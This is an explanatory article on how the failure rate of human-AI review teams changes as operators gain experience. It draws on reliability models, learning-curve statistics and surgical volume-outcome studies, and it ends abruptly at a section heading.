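# Measuring how the safety of human-AI teams changes as operators gain experience

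## Operator experience and the failure rate of a human-AI team

Many organisations have a person review an AI system's work before its errors can cause harm. For example, a radiologist may read an X-ray that software has already marked, or a doctor may edit a reply to a patient that a language model has drafted. The person and the system form a human-AI team, whose safety depends on how well they work together and changes as the person gains experience. Practice can make the person better at spotting the system's errors, but it can also lead them to check less or lose the skill of doing the job unaided. Attempts to measure the net effect draw on reliability engineering, medical and aviation records, and the psychology of automation. The results bear on who should oversee AI systems and when a qualification to do so should lapse.

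Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had all used AI software on chest X-rays for four years and who read about 31 such films a day. At that pace, a radiologist reviews the tenth AI-marked film on the first day and the thousandth after about 32 working days. The radiologists reported that they had learned where the software tends to go wrong, and that they recheck those findings carefully and move faster through the rest. This may well reflect growing skill, but moving faster through the rest also means giving it less scrutiny. Interviews cannot establish how many errors the radiologists catch or miss, so they cannot show whether the thousandth review is safer than the tenth.

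### Operator, team and failure

An operator is a person who works with an AI system or oversees it and can accept, correct or stop its output. The term covers both the user, who runs the system, and the overseer, who monitors it while someone else runs it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) treats these as separate roles. An overseer may be trained to spot AI failures without being an expert in the task. Both count as operators here because it makes sense to ask how many of the AI's errors get past either one.

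The team failure rate is the share of cases in which the operator and the AI together produce a harmful or wrong result. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied breast screening, where a human reader examines X-ray films with the help of a tool that highlights suspicious features. They count any wrong decision as a failure, even if it was the best decision possible on a misleading film, so a failure doesn't imply that the reader was at fault. The reader can fail by sending home a woman who has cancer or by recalling one who is healthy. It is usually better to count these failures separately because their consequences are very different.

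The team is the unit of measurement because the accuracy figures that developers publish describe only the AI system. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that an accurate model does not establish that clinicians reason more accurately when they use it.

### Splitting the failure rate

Suppose that an operator has handled n cases so far. Let e be the AI's error rate, m(n) the chance that the operator misses an error the AI has made, and w(n) the chance that the operator spoils an output that was correct. In any given case the AI is either wrong or right, so the team failure rate F(n) is

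F(n) = e · m(n) + (1 − e) · w(n)

Strigini and colleagues used the same split for their mammography readers, but without the n. They expected both of the reader's failure probabilities to change with experience but did not predict the direction, because readers might become more complacent about the tool's prompts or better at detecting its failures.

Some treatments leave out w. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats a human-AI team as failing only when the person and the AI both miss the same hazard. If the person finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 60%, the team misses 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of them. This multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently and the person works as well with the AI as without it. Strigini and colleagues considered a similar scheme but did not adopt it as their general model because they doubted both conditions. Films that are hard for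 the software may also be hard for the reader, and a reader may judge a feature differently once the software has marked it.

Spoiled outputs can matter a great deal. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates a security system whose alerts go to a human analyst who is 90% accurate. As the analyst's capacity grew from 12% of the alerts to all of them, the false alarms that led to action fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. Detection of real attacks also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst now reviewed every genuine alert and wrongly dismissed some. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which a person must distinguish signs of trouble from harmless noise. On that view m and w are linked, because an operator who grows suspicious of everything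 will miss fewer errors and spoil more correct outputs without getting any better at telling them apart.

Even with a perfect AI, where e is zero, the team still fails at the rate w. Strigini and colleagues point out that improving the machine will not lower this rate unless the reader's skills also change.

The miss rate itself has two sources, since an operator may never look at a wrong output, or may look and not see what is wrong. Let r(n) be the share of outputs that the operator checks and d(n) the chance of detecting an error when checking. Then

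m(n) = 1 − r(n) · d(n)

The product r · d is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the operator notices and corrects. A simulation with 20 primary care physicians shows why both factors are needed. The physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited, while 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors. The miss rate was therefore roughly 65% to 75%, and some physicians must have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error, which more checking alone would not have prevented.

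### A novice and a veteran

Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases and, for simplicity, that operators never make a correct output wrong. A novice checks 95% of outputs and detects 60% of the errors in the outputs they check. A veteran detects 85% of the errors in the outputs they check, but has come to check only 60% of outputs.

| Operator | AI error rate | Share checked | Detection when checked | Catch rate | Team failure rate |
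|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 95% | 60% | 57% | 2.15% |
| Veteran | 5% | 60% | 85% | 51% | 2.45% |
| Veteran, improved AI | 2% | 60% | 85% | 51% | 0.98% |

In a thousand cases the AI makes 50 errors. The novice lets about 21 or 22 of them through and the veteran 24 or 25, so the veteran's team is less safe even though the veteran is much better at judging outputs. To match the novice's miss rate, the veteran would have to check 67% of outputs (0.57 divided by 0.85). Experience lowers the miss rate only if detection improves by a larger factor than checking declines.

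Now the developer releases a better version, and the AI's error rate drops to 2%. The veteran's team fails in 0.98% of cases, less than half as often as before. The veteran still catches the same share of the AI's errors, but anyone who tracks only the failure rate will think the veteran has improved. If a later update makes the AI worse again, the failures will return, because only the AI had improved. The calculation also makes the favourable assumption that the veteran's behaviour stays the same. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers who perceive a more dependable tool might unconsciously become less attentive, although they may not notice the change where failures are very rare.

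Assuming that w is zero is just as generous. If the veteran spoils only 1% of correct outputs, then at an AI error rate of 2% the spoiled outputs add 0.98 percentage points to the team's failure rate, doubling it to 1.96%. The AI alone would fail in 2% of cases, so review by this operator barely helps. As the AI improves, fewer spoiled outputs are enough to cancel the benefit of review.

The formula assumes that operators check right and wrong outputs at the same rate, which understates the catch rate of a veteran who knows where the AI tends to fail. The Thai radiologists described aiming their checks at findings the software often gets wrong. If the veteran checks 60% of all outputs but 90% of the wrong ones, the catch rate rises to 76.5%, and the failure rate at the original 5% AI error rate falls to about 1.2%, well below the novice's. Strictly, the formula should use the share of the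 AI's errors that the operator checks, which can't be calculated from a log of how many outputs the operator opened.

Case mix, the difficulty and risk of the cases that an operator receives, complicates the comparison further. Strigini and colleagues gave an example, with invented but realistic values, in which one fifth of the cancers in a trial were difficult to find, compared with one tenth in the field. With the same readers, the same tool and no learning in between, the team missed 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in the field. Their figures also imply a catch rate of 39% in the trial and 54% in the field. An organisation that sends its hardest cases to its most senior staff can expect case mix to make experience look harmful.

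The team failure rate and the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the operator catches, need to be measured separately. An organisation can calculate the failure rate from outcomes and follow it on a CUSUM chart, a running total of evidence that is updated after every case and signals when it crosses a set limit. The catch rate requires a count of all the AI's errors, including those nobody noticed, which ordinary records seldom contain. A supervisor can address this by mixing planted cases with known answers into ordinary work to test whether the operator catches the errors. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for putting AI agents to work in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

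*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records who introduced and who caught each error in three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of the agents. The person also introduced errors, such as the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and the lead agent caught both.

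### What counts as experience

So far, n has been the number of cases an operator has handled. Plotting the failure rate against n gives a learning curve, which statisticians fit with several kinds of formula. Volume, by contrast, is the number of cases a person or institution handles in a given period, usually a year. A surgeon late in a career may have a very large n but a small volume.

A single n is too coarse for work with AI because experience in the field and experience with the system can differ. The 11 Thai radiologists had between 5 and 33 years in radiology, but all had exactly four years with AI software. The two kinds of experience may affect different parts of the formula. Knowledge of the field helps an operator recognise that an output is wrong, and so raises d. One of the radiologists thought that new graduates, who lack the clinical background, were more likely to trust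 the output without question. Knowledge of the system helps the operator know where to look.

Experience with a system may not carry over to its next version. An update can remove the errors an operator has learned to expect and introduce others, which leaves the operator checking in the wrong places. One AI developer interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong wanted training every time a hospital installs new software. By contrast, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that a car's driver-assistance features can change through an over-the-air update that comes with written notes but requires no exam or certification. A careful study would therefore separately count each operator's cases in the field, with this AI system, and with this version of it.

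A count of the cases an operator has handled should also include when they were handled, because a thousand cases last year are a different qualification from a thousand cases a decade ago. This matters for any credential, meaning formal permission to do a defined kind of work, given on stated evidence of competence. The classic argument for including dates is more than forty years old.

### Bainbridge and the decay of skill

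*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with chemical plants and similar industries, where automatic controls had taken over the routine work and people watched the controls and stepped in when something went wrong. Designers often automated because they thought operators were unreliable, but they left those same operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge wrote that after a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Mental skills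 deteriorate too, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge did not favour artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Planted cases carry the same risk if operators mistake the planted errors for the system's own. Bainbridge preferred giving operators a short period of hands-on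 control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

Later research named three parts of this worry. One is complacency, which means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. Complacency lowers r, but it is not the only possible cause of a low r, since an operator who skips half the outputs of a nearly faultless system may be using limited time sensibly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency arises when an operator has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention.

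Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available information shows that the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. In the formula, automation bias can lower d even when r is high, because the operator looks at the evidence and still follows the machine's advice.

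Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do the task without the AI. It may gradually lower d, as the operator loses the knowledge needed to judge the AI's outputs. Its full extent appears only when the AI is switched off or breaks down, and F(n) doesn't cover that situation because it describes the operator and the AI working together. A team's failure rate can therefore stay low and steady for years while the operator becomes unable to work alone. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance with and without the AI.

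## Statistical models of how failures fall with practice

Comparing one novice with one veteran gives only two points, which fit many different curves. The failure rate may have levelled off long before the veteran's latest case, may still be falling, or may have dipped and begun to rise. To find out which, an analyst fits a formula to the outcomes of many cases in the order operators handled them. Ramsay, Grant and colleagues (2001), in *Statistical assessment of the learning curves of health technologies*, trace the idea to a 1936 observation that aircraft took less labour to build as a manufacturer built more of them. Their report, written for the British health service, lists 16 formulas from medicine, psychology, manufacturing and aviation, though most of the debate has been about two of them.

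### Power and exponential curves

Let p(n) be the chance that an operator's nth case ends in failure. It can stand for the team failure rate or for one of its parts, such as the miss rate. The power curve is

p(n) = a + b · n^(−c)

and the exponential curve is

p(n) = a + b · exp(−n/k)

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. In both, a is the plateau, the failure rate that remains however much the operator practises. The amount that practice can remove is b, so the starting level is a + b. The speed of learning depends on c in the power curve and on k in the exponential curve, where k is the number of cases it takes to remove about 63% of b.

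If a is 2%, b is 8% and k is 50, the exponential curve gives a failure rate of 10% at the start, 4.9% at case 50 and 2.4% at case 150. The rate then levels off near 2%.

Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, distinguish the two curves by the share of the remaining improvement that each new case brings. This share is constant on an exponential curve, but on a power curve it is c/n, which shrinks with practice, as if the operator were running out of easy things to learn. A power curve with the same start, plateau and 4.9% at case 50 (which requires c to be about 0.26) is still at 4.2% at case 150 and 3.4% at case 1,000.

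An organisation that has seen only the first 50 cases could hardly choose between these forecasts, because the exponential curve predicts between three and four failures in those cases and the power curve predicts about three. The choice can be difficult even with more data. Ramsay and colleagues fitted three different curves to the operating times of three surgeons. The curves fitted each surgeon's times about equally well, and none explained more than 8% of the variation from one operation to the next.

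Neither curve allows for a slow start. Evans and colleagues therefore added a delay, τ, to each. The exponential version becomes

p(n) = a + b · (τ + 1) / (τ + exp(n/k))

which is the ordinary exponential when τ is zero. With τ at 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the failure rate at case 50 is 8.9% instead of 4.9%. In most of the kinds of task that they reanalysed, the delayed exponential described practice best. Those experiments measured how quickly people responded, so they don't establish the shape for failures. Still, a delay is plausible for someone reviewing an AI's work. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the operator meets about five errors in the first hundred, and learns little from any that nobody points out.

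### A curve that turns upward

All these curves fall and then level off, so an analyst who uses them has ruled out in advance the possibility that experience eventually makes the team less safe. To allow for growing complacency, one can add a term that starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling D:

p(n) = a + b · exp(−n/k) + D · (1 − exp(−n/M))

M sets how slowly complacency builds up. With D at 3% and M at 400, the failure rate falls to a low of about 3.3% around case 175, then climbs to about 4.75% by case 1,000. All the numbers in these examples were chosen to show the shapes of the curves, not estimated from any group of operators.

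| Case number | Exponential | Power | Exponential with complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 150 | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 400 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 4.75% |

Researchers who stopped at case 200 would see the complacent operator's failure rate settle at a little over 3% and would probably report that learning was complete. A longer study could also miss the change if it only compared the first 500 cases with the last 500, because the average failure rate would rise only from 4.1% to 4.5%.

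Adding the two effects is a simplification, because the formula for the miss rate multiplies the share of outputs checked by the chance of detecting an error. An analyst who has records of both should fit a curve to each. If the only record is whether each case went well or badly, the analyst can fit only the sum.

### One model for many operators

Operators start at different levels and learn at different speeds. Fitting a separate curve to each operator is rarely practical, because 30 cases with one failure reveal very little about how that person's failure rate changes. A mixed-effects model estimates a typical curve and how much operators vary around it. When an operator has few cases, the model pulls that person's estimated curve towards the typical one.

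For outcomes that are either failures or successes, the usual choice is a mixed-effects logistic model:

log[p / (1 − p)] = (α + u) + (β + v) · log(n) + γ · x

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of failure, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. On the right, α is the typical starting level and β the typical slope. Each operator has their own u and v, which measure how far that person departs from the typical start and slope. The model assumes that these departures follow bell curves and estimates the curves' widths. It accounts for case mix through x, a list of recorded case features such as the patient's age or the difficulty of the image, and γ gives the weight of each feature. If β were −0.3, each doubling of experience would cut the odds of failure by about 19%.

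With a negative slope, the failure rate in this version falls towards zero and never rises. An analyst who suspects a plateau or an upturn has to replace log(n) with something more flexible. In *Learning curve for open surgical repair of acute type A aortic dissection*, Hou, Huang and colleagues (2023) used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces whose shape comes largely from the data. They chose it because they recognised that the cut-offs in their first analysis, which grouped operations into blocks of ten, were arbitrary.

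Ramsay and colleagues tested a mixed-effects model on the operating times of ten surgeons who removed gall bladders by keyhole surgery. Differences between surgeons accounted for 15% of the variation in time, and the surgeons learned at different speeds. Failures were harder to model. In a trial of hernia repair, the team could not distinguish the slope of complications against experience from zero with any of three measures of experience. The team had about ten operators, and notes that statisticians often recommend 20 to 30 for such a model.

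How a study counts experience affects its estimate of how failures fall with practice. The hernia surgeons were supposed to have done at least ten of the operations before joining the trial, yet the analysis numbered each surgeon's first recorded operation as case one. A hospital that counts experience from the day it installed an AI tool would make the same mistake by ignoring any earlier use of the tool elsewhere.

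For work with AI, the model needs a separate log(n) term for each kind of experience (field, system and version), and x should record which version produced each output. The model can separate these effects only if the counts vary independently across operators. The Thai radiologists had all used AI software for the same length of time, so no model could estimate the effect of a year with the software by comparing them.

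### Averages that describe nobody

The average of many learning curves can have a shape that none of the individual curves has. As Evans and colleagues recount, Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 sets of practice data in 1981, averaged each across participants, and found that a power curve fitted better than an exponential in all 15. This result became known as the power law of practice. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort analysed participants individually in 17 data sets and found that the exponential fitted most participants' data better.

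The average failure rate of a group can fall like a power curve even when each operator's rate falls exponentially. For example, two operators might both start at a 10% failure rate and have a plateau of 2%, but learn at different speeds, with k equal to 20 for one and 200 for the other. Every 50 cases, the fast learner's remaining excess over the plateau falls by a constant 92% and the slow learner's by a constant 22%. The excess in their average failure rate, however, falls by 57% in the first 50 cases, 29% in the next 50 and 23% in the 50 after that. This percentage shrinks because both operators contribute to the early improvement, but later the fast learner has almost reached the plateau and nearly all further improvement comes from the slow learner.

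This causes a practical problem if someone uses the average curve to set a training requirement. Suppose an organisation wants a failure rate of 4% or less. The average curve reaches that rate after about 139 cases, but the fast learner reaches it after 28 and the slow learner after 277. A requirement of 139 cases would keep the fast learner in training longer than necessary and approve the slow learner at a failure rate of 6%. A mixed-effects model avoids much of this problem because it estimates a separate slope for each person.

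Evans and colleagues also checked whether the exponential fit better only because it was the more flexible formula. They compared the curves using a measure that rewards accurate prediction of unseen data, and they pooled information across participants without averaging their results. Exponential forms still performed better. For human-AI teams, the warning about averages is probably the more useful part of the debate, since a few years of failure records will seldom contain enough data to identify the exact formula.

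### Harder cases and departing operators

Harder cases can hide an operator's learning, as the gall bladder data show. In Ramsay and colleagues' model, a surgeon's two-hundredth operation was about 26% shorter than the tenth, but taking an X-ray of the bile ducts during an operation made it about 65% longer. A surgeon who operated without the X-ray at case 10 and with it at case 200 would therefore seem to have become slower, despite having become faster at comparable operations.

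Including such features in x removes the distortion only if someone has recorded them. Senior reviewers of AI output may receive the cases that a colleague found odd, and databases seldom record that judgment. Where possible, assigning a random share of cases without regard to seniority gives a cleaner comparison than any later adjustment. The bias can also run the other way. Ramsay and colleagues point out that the first patients to receive a new treatment may be fitter or sicker than later patients.

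If an analyst adjusts for experience as well as case mix, the result shows how an operator performs relative to others with similar experience. Duclos, Carty and colleagues (2012), in *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, compared two thyroid surgeons, one in the second year of practice and one who had started eight years earlier. When they adjusted only for patients, the junior surgeon seemed to perform poorly and the senior one well. When they also adjusted for experience, both results reversed. The second comparison is fairer to trainees and helps supervisors decide who needs coaching. Supervisors should not use it to decide who may work unsupervised, because patients bear the actual risk, not the risk relative to other beginners.

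When operators leave, a group's failure rate can fall with practice even if no individual improves. For example, a group might have ten operators whose failure rates never change, five at 6% and five at 2%, which gives a group rate of 4%. If the five weaker operators leave or move to other work after their hundredth case, the group's rate is 2% from then on, and a plot of failures against case number looks as if practice had halved the rate. Promotion could raise the group's rate instead if an organisation moves its best operators into management.

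In real data sets, few operators reach high case numbers. The ten gall bladder surgeons did between 31 and 727 operations each, but only three got past case 77, and beyond case 257 the group curve describes a single surgeon. In the heart surgery data that Hou and colleagues used, only 13 of the 17 surgeons had done more than 20 operations, so the lower death rates in later blocks come from a different mix of surgeons than those in earlier blocks. Duclos and colleagues drew a curve for the first eight years of a surgical career from records covering less than two years, by comparing surgeons at different stages. Surgeons who had already given up thyroid surgery were missing from the later part of the curve.

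A mixed-effects model helps here too, because it compares each operator with their own earlier results. In the ten-operator example, it would correctly find a slope of zero. But it cannot show how the operators who left would have developed if they had stayed. A study should at least report how many operators contribute to each part of the curve, and repeat the analysis with only those who reached the later cases.

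### How many cases rare failures require

If an operator's true failure rate is a constant p, the chance of handling n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. After 50 cases without a failure, the rate could still be 6%, and it takes 300 such cases to lower the bound to 1%. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure, which is a strong assumption for an operator whose job is to find errors that others have missed.

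Comparing two failure rates takes far more data. For a test with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the number of cases needed in each group is about

N = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% requires about 2,300 cases per group. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

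By the same formula, the patterns described so far would be hard to detect. Telling the novice's team, which failed in 2.15% of cases, from the veteran's team, which failed in 2.45%, would take about 39,000 cases from each. At the Thai radiologists' pace of 31 films a day, that is about five years' work, during which the novice would become experienced. The complacent operator's rise from 3.3% to 4.75% is a much larger change, but confirming it would still take about 2,900 cases at each level. No single operator in the example supplies that many, because the whole rise happens in fewer than 900 cases.

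Measuring rare failures therefore requires pooling data from many operators. But cases handled by the same person tend to be similar, so 2,300 cases from two operators provide less information about operators in general than 2,300 cases from fifty. The formula does not account for this similarity, so its result is a minimum.

### What reviews of surgical studies found

Surgery has the largest body of research on learning curves and failure, but reviewers have repeatedly found its statistics weak. *Assessment of the learning curve in health technologies* (Ramsay, Grant and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 272 studies. The most common method, used in 60% of them, was to split a series of cases into halves or thirds and compare the averages. Many studies gave no reason for where they split the series, so researchers could have chosen the split that showed the most improvement. Splitting also cannot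 locate the plateau or describe how quickly operators reached it. Only six studies treated experience as a continuous quantity while adjusting for other factors, and only one used a mixed-effects model. Nearly two thirds looked at a single operator or institution, so they could not show whether the learning they found was typical.

Later reviews suggest that statistical methods have improved unevenly. *The learning curve in endoscopic transsphenoidal skull-base surgery* covered 34 studies published between 2002 and 2022, of which 68% compared groups of cases without a clear rationale for the grouping. Some set the group boundaries after seeing where outcomes improved, which almost guarantees finding a learning curve. In *Learning curves in minimally invasive pancreatic surgery*, only four of 30 studies used regression models. CUSUM charts have become much more common and appear in about two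 thirds of the analyses in *Learning curves in robotic and laparoscopic colorectal surgery*, although a third still used an arbitrary approach.

Research on volume has a similar weakness. Levaillant, Marcilly and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the hospital volume-outcome relationship in surgery*, found that 80% of 403 studies treated hospital volume only as categories, never as a continuous number. Such studies can find that high-volume hospitals do better than low-volume ones, but they give little guidance on where to set a minimum between the two. Another 25 studies did not adjust for any differences between patients or hospitals.

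The choice of outcome may be the most serious problem. About 80% of the colorectal analyses defined the learning curve by measures taken during the operation, such as its duration, and only 23% used complications afterwards. Researchers often use duration because they can measure it in every operation, whereas complications are rare and need the large samples described above. Ramsay and colleagues considered duration a weak proxy because working faster does not necessarily mean working better and may increase the risk of complications. They looked outside medicine for a method suited to rare yes-or-no events and found no study that had tried to fit a learning curve to them.

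The equivalent shortcut for people who review AI output would be to measure how long each review takes. But review time can fall either because operators are getting better at spotting errors or because they have stopped looking for them.

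## Surgical and flight records on volume, experience and failure

Surgery and aviation have the longest records of how failures vary with practice. Hospitals count deaths and investigators count crashes whether or not the surgeon or pilot noticed a mistake. The records are also large enough to capture rare failures, and two of the biggest studies each cover more than two million patients. But like most ordinary records, they cannot show a catch rate. Busy surgeons and hospitals tend to have better results, but researchers have argued for more than forty years about whether practice is the reason.

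### Busy hospitals and busy surgeons

*Should operations be regionalized?* (Luft, Bunker and Enthoven, 1979) began the modern debate by comparing death rates for 12 kinds of operation at 1,498 American hospitals. For open-heart surgery, coronary bypass, surgery on blood vessels and one common prostate operation, death rates fell as the number of operations rose. Hospitals that did 200 or more of these a year had death rates 25% to 41% lower than hospitals that did fewer, after adjustment for case mix. For hip replacement, death rates leveled off at a much lower volume, and hospitals doing 50 to 100 a year did almost as well as those doing 200. Death rates for gall bladder removal were not related to volume.

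*Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer, Siewers and colleagues, 2002), a later study with far more patients, found the same unevenness. It covered about 2.5 million patients who had one of 14 heart, artery or cancer operations between 1994 and 1999 under Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covers most older Americans. Death rates differed most for surgery to remove part of the pancreas, from 16.3% at the hospitals that did it least often to 3.8% at those that did it most often. They differed least for carotid endarterectomy, which clears an artery in the neck to prevent a stroke, from 1.7% to 1.5%.

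If the hospital were responsible for the whole difference, preventing one death would take moving eight pancreatic patients, or 500 carotid patients, from the least busy hospitals to the busiest. By the sample-size formula for comparing two failure rates, detecting the pancreatic difference takes about 90 patients in each group. Detecting the carotid difference takes about 62,000 in each group, so no single hospital could do it from its own records.

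Busy hospitals usually have busy surgeons, so comparing hospitals does not show whether the hospital's experience or the surgeon's matters. Birkmeyer and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States* (2003), which covered 474,108 Medicare patients and eight operations. Patients of low-volume surgeons were more likely to die after every one of these operations. Their odds of death ranged from 1.24 times those of high-volume surgeons' patients for lung surgery to 3.61 times for pancreatic surgery. If 4% of a high-volume surgeon's patients died, the lower figure would mean that about 5% of a low-volume surgeon's comparable patients died, and the higher figure would mean about 13%.

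The team also found that surgeon volume accounted for all of the hospital effect in aortic valve replacement, 55% in pancreatic surgery, 49% in coronary bypass and 24% in lung surgery. One proposed explanation is that the surgeon matters most when the result depends on skill during the operation and patients go home soon, while the hospital matters most when patients need long intensive or respiratory care. The lung surgery result fits this explanation. In AI oversight, the equivalent of the hospital is everything around the operator, such as a second reviewer who may catch what the first one missed.

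### Reviews and a null result

Most reviews find that patients of high-volume surgeons do better. *Relationship between surgeon volume and outcomes* (Morche, Mathes and Pieper, 2016) examined 32 systematic reviews covering 15 operations or conditions, and found the clearest evidence for colorectal cancer, breast cancer and weight-loss surgery. In the most recent colorectal review, patients of high-volume surgeons had 23% lower odds of dying soon after the operation. The same review found no significant difference for rectal cancer alone.

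The number of reviews makes the evidence look larger than it is. The six reviews of colorectal cancer included 77 studies in total, but only 40 different ones. About half of the 32 reviews either did not report precisely how they judged the quality of their included studies or did not present the results. Morche and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not support any particular minimum number of operations.

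A more recent review, *Volume–outcome relationship in anatomical and non-anatomical liver resections* (Campione, Modrow and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps in 38 publications covering about 552,000 patients. Higher-volume hospitals generally had fewer deaths and complications, although the size of the benefit depended on the operation, the outcome and the study's cutoff for high volume. Only nine of the publications looked at surgeon volume, so researchers know less about how often a liver surgeon should operate than about how often a hospital should. All 38 relied on past records, and nobody had run a randomised trial.

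Hip fracture repair is the best-studied case in which volume seems to make little difference. In *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures*, Wiegers, Sewalt and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 studies with just over two million patients, but could combine figures on surgeon volume and deaths from only four. The combined odds ratio was 0.92 in favour of high-volume surgeons (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). For hospital volume it was 0.87 (0.73 to 1.04). Neither result is statistically significant.

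Practice may still have an effect. About 3% of the low-volume surgeons' patients died in hospital, and the interval is consistent with a rate of about 2.3% to 3.3% for high-volume surgeons. A fall from 3% to 2.3% would matter to patients. The four studies' results also differed, and the review estimates that the true odds ratio in a new setting might lie anywhere from 0.44 to 1.94. Inconsistent definitions of volume are part of the problem. One study classed a hospital with 62 cases a year as high-volume and another classed it as low-volume, while the review itself is inconsistent about the dividing line for surgeons, giving it as 15 patients a year in one place and 35 in another.

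Death may also be the wrong outcome for judging a hip surgeon. Most of the patients are very old, and their survival depends on their general health and how long they wait for the operation, so a surgeon could improve a great deal without changing the death rate much. The same could happen with an operator who reviews AI output, if the organisation tracks only serious harms and most of those have causes the operator cannot affect.

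### Yearly volume and cumulative experience

All these studies measure yearly volume, which cannot show where a surgeon is on the learning curve. A surgeon who has done five operations a year for thirty years has done 150 in total, and a new colleague who does 50 a year will pass that total in just over three years.

In *The Surgical Learning Curve for Prostate Cancer Control After Radical Prostatectomy*, Vickers, Bianco and colleagues (2007) measured experience as the total number of prostate removals a surgeon had already done. They used the records of 7,765 men treated by 72 surgeons at four American centres, and adjusted for how advanced each cancer was. The predicted chance that the cancer would return within five years was 17.9% if the surgeon had done 10 earlier operations and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250. The curve began to level off only at around 250 operations. Cancer can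 take years to return, and this slow feedback may be one reason the improvement took so many cases.

Hou and colleagues found a much shorter learning curve for emergency repair of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. They followed 17 junior surgeons in Taiwan, starting with each surgeon's first such operation, for a total of 704 operations. The share of patients who died in hospital was 15.0% in a surgeon's first ten operations, 13.1% in the next ten, 7.3% in the ten after that and 9.0% from then on. The rise from 7.3% to 9.0% is too small to show that surgeons got worse again, since the 7.3% represents only eight deaths. Their smoothed curve for the death rate fell below 10% at about the 25th operation.

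The Taiwanese surgeons who took longer to do their first 25 operations also had higher patient death rates, with a correlation of 0.61. If the pace of gaining experience matters, a count of cases is incomplete without their dates, as Bainbridge's argument about unused skills would suggest. But the correlation is based on at most 13 surgeons and is only just statistically significant. It could also have arisen because heads of department gave fewer of these operations to surgeons who were doing badly.

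Any general improvement in anaesthesia or intensive care would also look like learning, because the operations took place between 2005 and 2018 and a surgeon's thirtieth case came later than the first. In the Taiwanese data, the death rate among patients who waited at least 1.8 hours before surgery fell from 18.8% in the surgeons' first ten operations to 5.0% after the thirtieth. There was no downward trend among patients who went in sooner. This difference is hard to explain by skill at the operating table alone. It may be chance, since this is one subgroup among several, but experienced surgeons may also be better at choosing which patients can safely wait.

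Experience may eventually stop helping. In *Influence of experience on performance of individual surgeons in thyroid surgery* (2012), Duclos and colleagues examined 3,574 operations by 28 surgeons in France. Surgeons with 20 or more years of practice had about three times the odds of lasting damage to the nerve that controls the vocal cords, and more than seven times the odds of lasting loss of the glands that regulate calcium. Surgeons aged between 35 and 50 had the best results.

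This resembles a decades-long learning curve that eventually turns upward. But the confidence intervals are very wide, from 1.07 to 8.80 for nerve damage and from 1.79 to 31.99 for the calcium problem. The study also compared different surgeons during one period instead of following the same surgeons as they aged. Older surgeons may have trained in different techniques, and colleagues may have sent them harder patients in ways the records did not capture. If the decline is real, complacency could be a cause, but so could failing eyesight, less steady hands or outdated methods. For people who review AI output, the upturn might come later or not at all, because they don't need steady hands. It might also come sooner, because an AI system can change completely within a year.

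### Practice, referral or rescue

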